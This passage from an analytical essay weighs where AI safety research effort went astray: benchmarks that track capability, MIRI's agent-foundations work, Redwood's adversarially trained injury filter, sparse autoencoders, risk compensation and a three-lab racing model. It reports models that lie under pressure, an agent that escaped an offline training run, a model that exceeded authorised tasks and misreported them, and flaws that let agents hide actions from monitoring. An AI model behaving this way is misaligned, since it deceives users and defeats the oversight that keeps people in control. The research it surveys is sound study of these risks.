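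For comparison, the mathematics parts of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The benchmarks of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The team counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, arranged so that a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
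|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safety training | −31.4% |
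| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report better "safety" scores without doing anything specifically for safety, which the team called safetywashing. They thought grant applications also encouraged this by giving researchers a reason to present capabilities work as safety work.

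Small choices in how to measure a property made a large difference. One example is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In language models, a common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Another measure, which removes the part of the Brier score that rewards accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

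In their forum summary *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argued that safety researchers should work on the properties that do not improve with scale and leave those that do to capabilities researchers. They worried that if AI research became automated, developers might set aside only a little computing power for safety, and that researchers would use it on goals roughly equivalent to making systems more intelligent.

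The rule works only if the benchmark captures the property it is meant to measure. People can prefer a chatbot's answers while it pursues a goal they would reject, so a high correlation between MT-Bench scores and capability does not show that greater capability will solve alignment. Ren and colleagues recognised that current alignment benchmarks miss any dangerous edge cases that persist in more capable models. But they concluded that alignment theory, the practice of reasoning from broad risks down to research problems, was a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research. Their correlations show that such reasoning is a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, but they don't test whether the threat models behind it are right.

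QuALITY raises a similar difficulty. Researchers use it for experiments on scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. These experiments test whether a method helps a weaker supervisor reach the right answer, not whether stronger models answer the questions better on their own, which they predictably do.

Readers of the forum summary criticised the statistics. shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect what developers did in the past. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP would turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received special safety treatment. nostalgebraist thought the slope mattered more than the correlation, because a score that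 rises by half a point between the weakest and strongest models is useless for advertising, even if it correlates perfectly with capability. adamk, who co-wrote the summary, largely accepted both points and defended the correlations as a practical starting point.

When *safety-washing* was still a general charge against companies that exaggerate their concern for safety, a commenter on *Beware safety washing* feared that people would use the word as a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different idea of safety. The commenter's example was work against bias and hateful output, which some people dismiss as unrelated to real safety. In the 2024 measurements, most of the bias benchmarks did not track capability.

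### What later studies found

Several of the same researchers later built a test that separates knowing the truth from telling it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that pressured them to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement, then asked neutral questions about the same facts to establish what the models believed. They counted a model as lying if what it wrote under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). A benchmark like TruthfulQA would have hidden this difference.

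The −59.9% correlation was less secure than it looked. Other ways of scoring honesty gave weaker correlations, and the team claimed only that honesty does not improve with scale in a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark*. A later post, *Smarter Models Lie Less*, argues that newer models show the opposite trend, with one version of Claude 4 Sonnet avoiding lies 95% of the time. Its author warns that this is a single benchmark, that the score does not penalise evasive answers, and that a smart enough model might recognise a test and pretend to be honest. Still, shash42's objection would lead one to expect a trend that reverses within a generation or so of models. A funder who had moved money into honesty research because of the −59.9% would soon have needed to reconsider.

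Even a benchmark that is independent of capability can misdirect effort. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that people had already identified and defined. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Developers trying to raise these scores may neglect failures that nobody has written a test for.

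The evidence is less settled for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that the link between safety scores and capability depends heavily on the scoring method. In one of the four, R-Judge, models sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. When the team gave both kinds of record equal weight, the results correlated with a standard knowledge test at 71%. When they counted only how often a model correctly passed the safe records, the correlation was 16%. R-Judge's official score is more seriously flawed, because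 a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models that produced valid results.

The choice of models mattered as much. With seven models, Wang and colleagues seemed to have found a trade-off, with a correlation of −64% between passing safe records and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 50% in either direction. A funder who relied on one small comparison could easily have shifted money because of chance.

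## Research programmes whose premises failed or weakened

Misallocated effort is easiest to study in programmes that their own researchers later gave up or cut back. Three of these are well documented: MIRI's theoretical work on idealised agents, Redwood Research's attempt to build a nearly perfect filter, and the effort to read neural networks with sparse autoencoders. Capable people spent between one and eleven years on each before they changed course.

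### MIRI and the theory of idealised agents

By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the search for a mathematical account of how a reasoning machine should form beliefs and make decisions. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued that researchers could make progress on these questions immediately, and that the results would make aligned systems easier to develop later. MIRI wanted a design that would reliably pursue a given set of goals, even in situations its programmers had not foreseen.

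Standard theories describe an idealised agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and interacts with the world only through fixed inputs and outputs. A real machine has limited computing power and is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's researchers tried to develop theories without these simplifications. One result was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi.

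MIRI was betting that it could clarify basic concepts such as "optimisation", or find a more transparent way to build AI, before developers reached human-level AI by trial and error. The premise was only partly that advanced AI would look nothing like today's language models. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that staff were already giving more weight to scenarios in which human-level AI resembled the machine learning of the time. In *2018 update*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, argued that such a system would be too opaque to align. He also pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding it, so developers might get there by trial and error too.

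People gave different accounts of how the theory would make AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted them into four arguments:

| Argument | What the theory must achieve | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Improve understanding of some ways AI could fail | It might advance AI capabilities as well |
| Deconfusion | Let people think clearly about agency, even without a finished theory | Work on machine learning also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may not help anyone align a system |
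| Precise specification | Let people build at least one advanced system that they understand | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
| Prediction | Predict roughly how any advanced system will act, however people built it | The same as for precise specification |

Shah and Christiano both doubted that anyone would find an exact theory. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy thought even an exact one might not help, since the closest earlier examples did not seem to apply to real AI systems. Dai gave the risk of advancing AI capabilities as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

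The success of language models most weakens the argument from precise specification, because companies built very capable systems without any such theory. It weakens the argument from prediction less, since a theory that covered every system would cover language models too, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the argument from prediction. The argument from deconfusion is hard to test because almost nothing that happens in AI could refute it.

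MIRI graded its own progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Its work on logical uncertainty and a related topic received a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance, which concerns designs that survive human mistakes, received a 1 in both years, although the forecast had been 3. Value specification, the problem of telling a system what people want, received a 1 and then a 2. The research was going well on abstract reasoning and badly on the two topics closest to making a system do what people intend. The grades reflected the largest technical result in each area, so a high grade did not mean that the work had made anyone safer.

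In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to an engineering programme. Its staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that developers use to train modern neural networks. They kept most results secret in case publishing them helped others build dangerous AI sooner. Soares conceded that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work, and that the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments.

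Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. One reason for giving up was that work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought human-level AI might arrive.

That verdict applied to the engineering programme, not agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed at MIRI until June 2024, when it left to continue independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

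Language models contributed to that pessimism. Some MIRI staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and the models made it seem more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no new ideas. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities, with the goal of an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

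Two of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Bernardi argued that today's systems get their abilities from huge amounts of training data, not from working out how to maximise a reward from first principles. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, replied that researchers did much of this theory before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He said that the best work was now all empirical, but that such work had looked much less promising three or four years earlier.

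His defence is strong for the first years of agent foundations and weaker after that. By 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots from human judgements, an early form of the method that companies later used on chatbots. MIRI knew about such research and had its own machine learning agenda, but it prioritised other work because it thought that making existing kinds of system more robust would not be enough. If that strategic judgement was wrong, the lack of capable models does not excuse it.

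*Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* offers a better argument for MIRI's choice, which is that the research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The two-world model gave the same reason to fund neglected work. In 2017 MIRI planned to spend only $2.1–2.5 million. But from 2019 to 2023 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year (MIRI, 2024), and for part of that time its main programme was largely secret. Cotra complained that secret research gets little criticism from people with other perspectives. Funders had to rely heavily on MIRI's own word to judge whether the larger spending was producing useful research.

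MIRI's own leaders believe events have refuted its hope of finding the theory it was looking for in time. It is still disputed whether anyone can align a superintelligent system without something like that theory.

Some of the concepts survived. MIRI's researchers helped to define corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI also counted among its work on agent foundations a paper by Hubinger and four others on inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Such a system might behave well in training and badly afterwards, and Redwood designed its project partly with this possibility in mind.

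### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research worried that a powerful system might behave well almost all the time and still cause a catastrophe with a single failure. It hoped to make such failures extremely rare through adversarial training, in which people or programs search for inputs on which a model fails and developers then train the model on those inputs.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely the new sentence was to describe or imply a new injury. The system kept generating sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because contractors could recognise them fairly easily.

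The team trained its first classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, a tenth of them injurious. Contractors then wrote passages that the classifier wrongly accepted, which added 1,492 training examples. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased such passages to produce 12,514 more. Finally, the team gave contractors a tool that let them click on a word and see possible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's estimate. This yielded another 4,904 examples. The team retrained the classifier as the examples came in and measured two things:

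| Measure | No filter | Filter before adversarial training | Filter after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injurious completions of ordinary stories | 2.4% | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Time a contractor with the tools needed to find a failure | – | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The team cut the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.003% without adversarial training, by setting the first classifier so strictly that it rejected a third of the proposed sentences. The further fall to 0.002% may be chance, because the 0.003% figure comes from only two failures in about 100,000 test passages. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a halving from 0.003% would require checking about 1.5 million filtered sentences per classifier. At the team's stated cost of about $10,000 for 30,000 sentences, that comes to roughly half a million dollars per classifier.

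The times in the table matter more for the original worry. Finding one failure of the first classifier would mean checking about 30,000 random sentences, but a contractor with the tools needed 13 minutes and about $8. Adversarial training only doubled that time. A filter can therefore look almost perfect in ordinary use and still be easy to beat on purpose, which Ziegler and colleagues expected powerful misaligned systems might try to do.

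Later in 2022 the team acknowledged that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes with the tools, one member had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through. An informal test had also suggested that the tools made contractors ten times as fast, but a direct comparison showed that they were only about twice as fast at finding the mild examples they usually found.

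The team had several explanations. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they described borderline injuries, and the classifier had few blatant ones to train on. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tools, so contractors could repeat the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to spot the style of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

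The task was also a problem. A small model could miss an injury because it had not understood the sentence. A larger model would have missed fewer injuries, but that would have taught the team little about a system that understands a harm and causes it anyway. The team thought it should have chosen a task in which only a competent model could cause the catastrophe.

Outside critics at first called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defences without success. An academic who had advised Redwood answered that people can say this about any ambitious project after it fails, and that colleagues had expected some of his own most successful projects to fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a reasonable problem but handled the project badly, mainly by taking too long to notice that its approach was not working.

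The critics said they did not object to the choice of problem either, but they still thought a more thorough reading of earlier research, or advice from specialists, would have warned the team that it was allowing attackers unusual freedom. They granted that too much reading might lead researchers to dismiss ideas too easily. The adviser still disagreed, but he admitted the team had taken on two hard things at once: attackers who could write anything, and a definition of failure that only people could apply. Since Redwood cared mainly about the attackers, the adviser would have started with the simplest task that allowed them.

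The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because "the problem" could mean adversarial training in general or the injury task in particular. Studying adversarial training was reasonable because many alignment proposals relied on it. The injury task was a poor way to study it, by the team's own later account, and running the project better would not have fixed that. The team did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, since its own mistakes could explain the result. The project therefore gives little evidence for or against the premise.

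The work did get into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and it gave Redwood tools for finding failures. The team moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, but stopped those too after several months of disappointing progress. The adviser thought the team should have been able to decide after one or two months, and blamed part of the delay on unfamiliarity with earlier research. Redwood later became better known for AI control, the search for safeguards that work even if an AI system is trying to get round them.

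### Sparse autoencoders

The lie detector in the earlier examples would have to find out what a chatbot represents internally. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings, might make this possible. Hubinger told McLean that it was the only way to rule out deception completely. Cotra thought that researchers had made no real progress and did not even have a good definition of the goal.

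One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite this tangled activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes a model's activity at one point, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

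Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, each *f* (zero or more) measures how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first part penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and name the feature, for example "legal language".

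The premise was that these features would be the units the model computes with. If so, researchers could find the features for deception or harmful intent and monitor them. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because an autoencoder can score well on both parts of it and still split one concept across many features or lose a detail that matters for safety.

Autoencoder results on small language models drew wide interest in 2023. By mid-2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, and Google DeepMind had released hundreds of autoencoders for its openly available Gemma models. Researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the model's activity and how easily people could interpret the features.

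In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team published a more practical test of whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team compared them with linear probes, a much older method that needs little compute. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and flags a request when the sum exceeds a threshold.

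The linear probe worked almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the copy had lost relevant information.

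The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though it had found them fairly helpful for spotting flaws in datasets.

The original choice was reasonable, because the method needed no labelled examples and seemed to address a real obstacle. The field's confidence in it was less well supported. As with safety benchmarks whose scores rise by themselves, researchers could make the copies more accurate and the features more readable for years without learning whether anyone was better at catching a dangerous model.

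The March test does not refute the whole premise, however, because harmful intent is a concept the researchers already had in mind and had labelled examples of. Researchers cannot train a probe to detect something nobody has thought of, whereas an autoencoder may reveal an unexpected feature. If a chatbot deceived its users in an unfamiliar way, researchers might need an autoencoder to find out what to look for and a probe to monitor it.

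In December 2025 the DeepMind team described a "pragmatic" programme in which researchers would start from a safety problem, choose a task on which they could measure progress, and try the simplest method first. A complete explanation of a network would no longer be their main goal.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal the same month. He argued that a full explanation matters most when two possibilities look the same from outside, such as an honest model and one that is only pretending to be honest. He also pointed to progress on networks trained with most of their connections set to zero, in which researchers can isolate a small circuit and check whether it is enough to produce a given behaviour.

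The dispute depends largely on whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on a system that hides its goals. DeepMind's results favour simple methods where researchers have reliable examples of the behaviour they fear. They are less informative about deception that no one has managed to label, which is the case Gao cares about most. But the research he prefers has yet to progress from explaining small circuits to explaining a leading commercial model.

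### How long it took to find out

The programmes ran for very different lengths of time before their researchers changed course. For each programme, the last column gives a test the researchers could have run much earlier.

| Programme | Duration | What changed minds | A possible earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations | 2013–2024 | Leaders' belief that too little time remained | Use the theory to predict how a small trained network behaves in new situations, and compare it with a rule of thumb |
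| MIRI's engineering programme | 2017–2020 | Slow progress | Build a toy system by the new method and see whether outsiders understand it better than an equally able neural network |
| Redwood's injury filter | 2021–2022 | Failures on random samples and a blatant failure that a team member found | Have a team member hunt for blatant failures after the first retraining |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023–2025 at DeepMind | Worse results than linear probes | Run the same comparison on the first small language models |

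Of the missed tests, Redwood's would have taken the least effort, since the exploding-eyes example took 40 minutes to write. The autoencoder comparison would also have taken fairly little effort in 2023, although researchers could have responded to a poor result by saying that the method was new and would improve. The method did improve over the next two years, so an early failure would have been a reason to limit the field's investment rather than end it.

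Theory is harder to test early. Soares gave the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects by following intuitions he could not put into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed Faraday's work in a few equations. An impatient funder might have given up on Faraday. But Faraday had no deadline, whereas Soares described haste as essential. If MIRI was right that time might be short, it could not have relied on a theory that would take several decades to validate, however good the theory was. A stopping rule written in 2013 could have accounted for this.

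An early test is also more useful if a bad result shows what went wrong. Soares could not tell whether MIRI's engineering programme had failed because of its theory or its execution, and Redwood had the same difficulty with adversarial training. DeepMind's comparison was more informative because the probe and the autoencoder worked from the same internal activity. The probe's success showed that the information was there, so the team could trace much of the problem to the autoencoder.

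## When safer systems lead developers to go faster

The programmes in the last section disappointed because their methods did not work well enough. Even safety research that works can achieve less than its funders expect if developers respond by taking risks they would otherwise have avoided.

This response is called risk compensation, which means behaving less carefully because something has become safer. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) distinguishes it from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm. With risk compensation, who bears the harm doesn't change, but each risky act is less likely to cause it.

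Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a better lie detector would cut this to 6% if nothing else changed. The managers trust the detector and skip a month of other tests, which raises the risk to 7% and loses a quarter of the gain. If they skipped enough tests to bring the risk back to 10%, the detector would have no net benefit, and if they skipped even more, it would have made a catastrophe more likely. Whether a safety improvement reduces risk therefore depends on how strongly developers respond to it.

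### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai argued that solving a safety problem can do harm even if the solution works perfectly. He called a problem legible if company leaders and officials can see and understand it. A chatbot telling a tester how to make nerve gas is an example. Leaders and officials overlook an illegible problem because it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. An example might be a chatbot whose advice slowly makes millions of users worse at judging moral questions.

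Dai argued that leaders are unlikely to release a system, or to let others release it, while a legible problem looks unsolved. They may well release it with an illegible problem, because they don't know the problem is there. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. He thought the most valuable work was making illegible problems legible, ahead of solving them directly, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders cannot see.

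The argument depends heavily on whether leaders would wait until the legible problem is solved. Suppose a system will cause a catastrophe unless someone has solved both a legible and an illegible problem before its release. The company's own researchers would need six years to solve the legible problem, and a grant would cut this to four. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone solves the illegible problem. If the leaders wait until the legible problem is solved, the grant moves the release from year six to year four, which raises the chance of a catastrophe from 53% (0.9⁶) to 66% (0.9⁴). But if the leaders will release the system in year four regardless, a catastrophe is certain without the grant and 66% likely with it.

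The grant adds about 12.5 points of risk if leaders wait and removes about 34.4 points if they don't. It therefore does net harm only if the chance that they wait is above 34.4/(34.4 + 12.5), or about 73%. These numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different threshold.

Several of Dai's readers doubted that leaders wait. One pointed out that everyone could already see unsolved alignment problems and nobody was stopping. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another reader expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

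Another reader distrusted any argument for avoiding a clear improvement because others will react badly to it. Someone replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if people release it too early or fail to secure it.

Dai himself raised an objection, which he attributed to Christiano, that still applies if leaders do wait. Solving an illegible problem may require solving a legible one first. For example, researchers might have to learn how to align today's chatbots before they can align systems that know more than their supervisors. Dai responded by asking how promising that route is, and whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable.

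### What OpenAI did when it found problems

OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 partly test whether leading developers wait. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that was supposed to be offline exploited a network flaw during a training run on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and any tool use for its most capable models.

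During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

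The company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". One improvement was that it gave up less often when a task became difficult. OpenAI plans to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

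Both decisions support Dai's premise to some extent. OpenAI's leaders held back when they saw a problem, and training resumed once engineers had fixed the known flaws. On 22 October Redwood and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported several less obvious weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

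But eleven days is a short wait, and pausing training is different from holding back a product. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. A better test would be a problem that endangered the public without making the product less useful to customers. In September OpenAI made the earlier GPT-6 Astra available with restrictions on its cyber abilities, even though OpenAI rated those abilities as critical. Other companies may be less willing to wait, and Anthropic had already withdrawn a pledge to pause. Leaders therefore seem to delay in response to some problems, and for limited periods. This evidence is too weak to support the 73% confidence in the invented example, but strong enough that a funder should take Dai's effect into account.

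### The warning-sign thermostat

The September 2026 post arguing that outside grants can displace companies' own safety spending also described a second mechanism, which works like a thermostat. Accidents and other warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. Warning signs then become rarer, people worry less and the effort falls again. The effort settles at a level that seems adequate given the warning signs people see. That level may be far too low, because an AI system that schemes to seem friendly gives few warning signs.

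This mechanism affects even safety work that nobody else would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems would cause 100 incidents a year if nobody made any effort to prevent them, and that each unit of effort prevents one. Companies and governments make four units of effort for each incident that still happens, so they settle at 80 units and 20 incidents. A charity then pays for 10 more units. Incidents fall to 18, and companies and governments cut their effort to 72 units, so the charity's 10 units raise the total by only 2, to 82.

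In this example the charity still does some good. The gain would disappear only if companies and governments responded without limit to the slightest change in the number of incidents. The argument that such work could be harmful depends on a further assumption, that a large incident might lead governments to do something much better than usual, such as sign a treaty. The incident would have to happen before AI systems are able to take over, since after that a failure might be a takeover instead of a warning. The post's author thinks the harm would be small, because without the extra safety work, small incidents might come earlier and prompt the same work anyway.

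The author's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The author thinks that OpenAI's safety effort had not kept up with its models, and that the incident sharply raised awareness of the risk. The author would welcome more warning signs, such as AI systems that copy themselves out of a company and hack data centres and cryptocurrencies before people contain them. The post concedes that the thermostat works slowly and jerkily, and that governments may do too little or too much.

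The obvious ethical objection is that the victims of such incidents have not agreed to serve as a warning. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Rai mentions an experimental model that got into an Australian health system database. Someone who could have prevented that intrusion but allowed it in the hope of a better law would have used patients' records to persuade politicians. Many people would consider this wrong even if the law passed.

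The plan also faces practical objections. It requires incidents large enough to frighten governments but small enough to contain, and nobody can choose the size of an accident. People may not know at that point whether AI systems could already take over, so a misjudgment could lead to the catastrophe itself. If the public learned that safety researchers had left a known fault unrepaired to make a point, it would have good reason to ignore their next warning.

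People can also make dangers visible without exposing anyone to them. OpenAI's agents found ways to escape in a controlled exercise, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in a review. The UK's AI Security Institute found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks. Advocates can also explain incidents that have already happened. A friend of the post's author found that German politicians were often shocked when he explained the Hugging Face break-in to them in detail. Tests may persuade fewer people than real damage does, but they do the public much less harm.

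This approach also fits Dai's advice to make hidden problems visible. One of his readers proposed going further and convincing leaders that there may be important problems they cannot yet see. Leaders who accepted that would be less likely to release a system just because a list of problems had been solved.

### A model of three racing companies

Dai's argument and the thermostat argument each give a mechanism but no estimate of its size. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much of a safety gain competing companies would offset by going faster. The calculation uses a model of three AI companies with illustrative numbers.

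The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, among three uses. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, which makes its systems more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At this speed, the period lasts 18 months. Labs can change the share they give to capability research, but the safety share stays fixed.

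The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs:

λ = (*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × *e*⁻ˢ

Here *h* is the danger of using a system of a given capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable one. Both rise with capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies every later hazard by *e*^(−1.03), or about 36%. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more knowledge but spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Gan sets the hazards so that the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

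Labs accept this risk partly because they compete for a prize, which Gan assumes is worth half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab that is one year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. Each lab also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals.

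Add up the hazard over all the months and the total at full speed is 1.39. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values a reward that comes a month later), κ is the advantage of a month's head start, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. If the three labs chose a common speed for their joint benefit, they would accept a month's delay even if it reduced the risk by only 0.0025, because delaying together wouldn't change their chances of winning. They would take 69 months, and the risk would be 6%.

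Now suppose each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge. At unchanged speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less hazard left to remove, another month of delay is worth less to each lab. The labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66%. They have given back about 3 of the 12 points. Gan also tried other yields:

| Safety yield compared with baseline | Risk if labs keep their speed | Compute for capability research after labs respond | Risk after labs respond |
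|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 125% | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 150% | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
| 200% | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

For the three higher yields, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, but better safety research still lowers the risk every time. At double the yield, the labs already spend as much as they can on capability research (95%, since 5% goes to safety), which limits how much more of the gain they can cancel.

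The top row of the table suggests that withholding safety research would not slow a race. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive, because they then learn too little by waiting to justify the delay, and the risk rises to 89%.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research and set the value of a head start to produce that share. The model therefore cannot show that competition leads real companies to put that much compute into capability research.

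These results depend heavily on the starting risk. If it is 25%, the difference in risk between racing and a common speed shrinks from 69 points to 21. Below about 11.8%, no head start is valuable enough to produce the assumed race. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. The figures for how much of a safety gain labs give up by going faster cover only the 75% case, and they don't account for the possibility that companies cut their own safety spending when outsiders do more safety work.

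### The White House Accord

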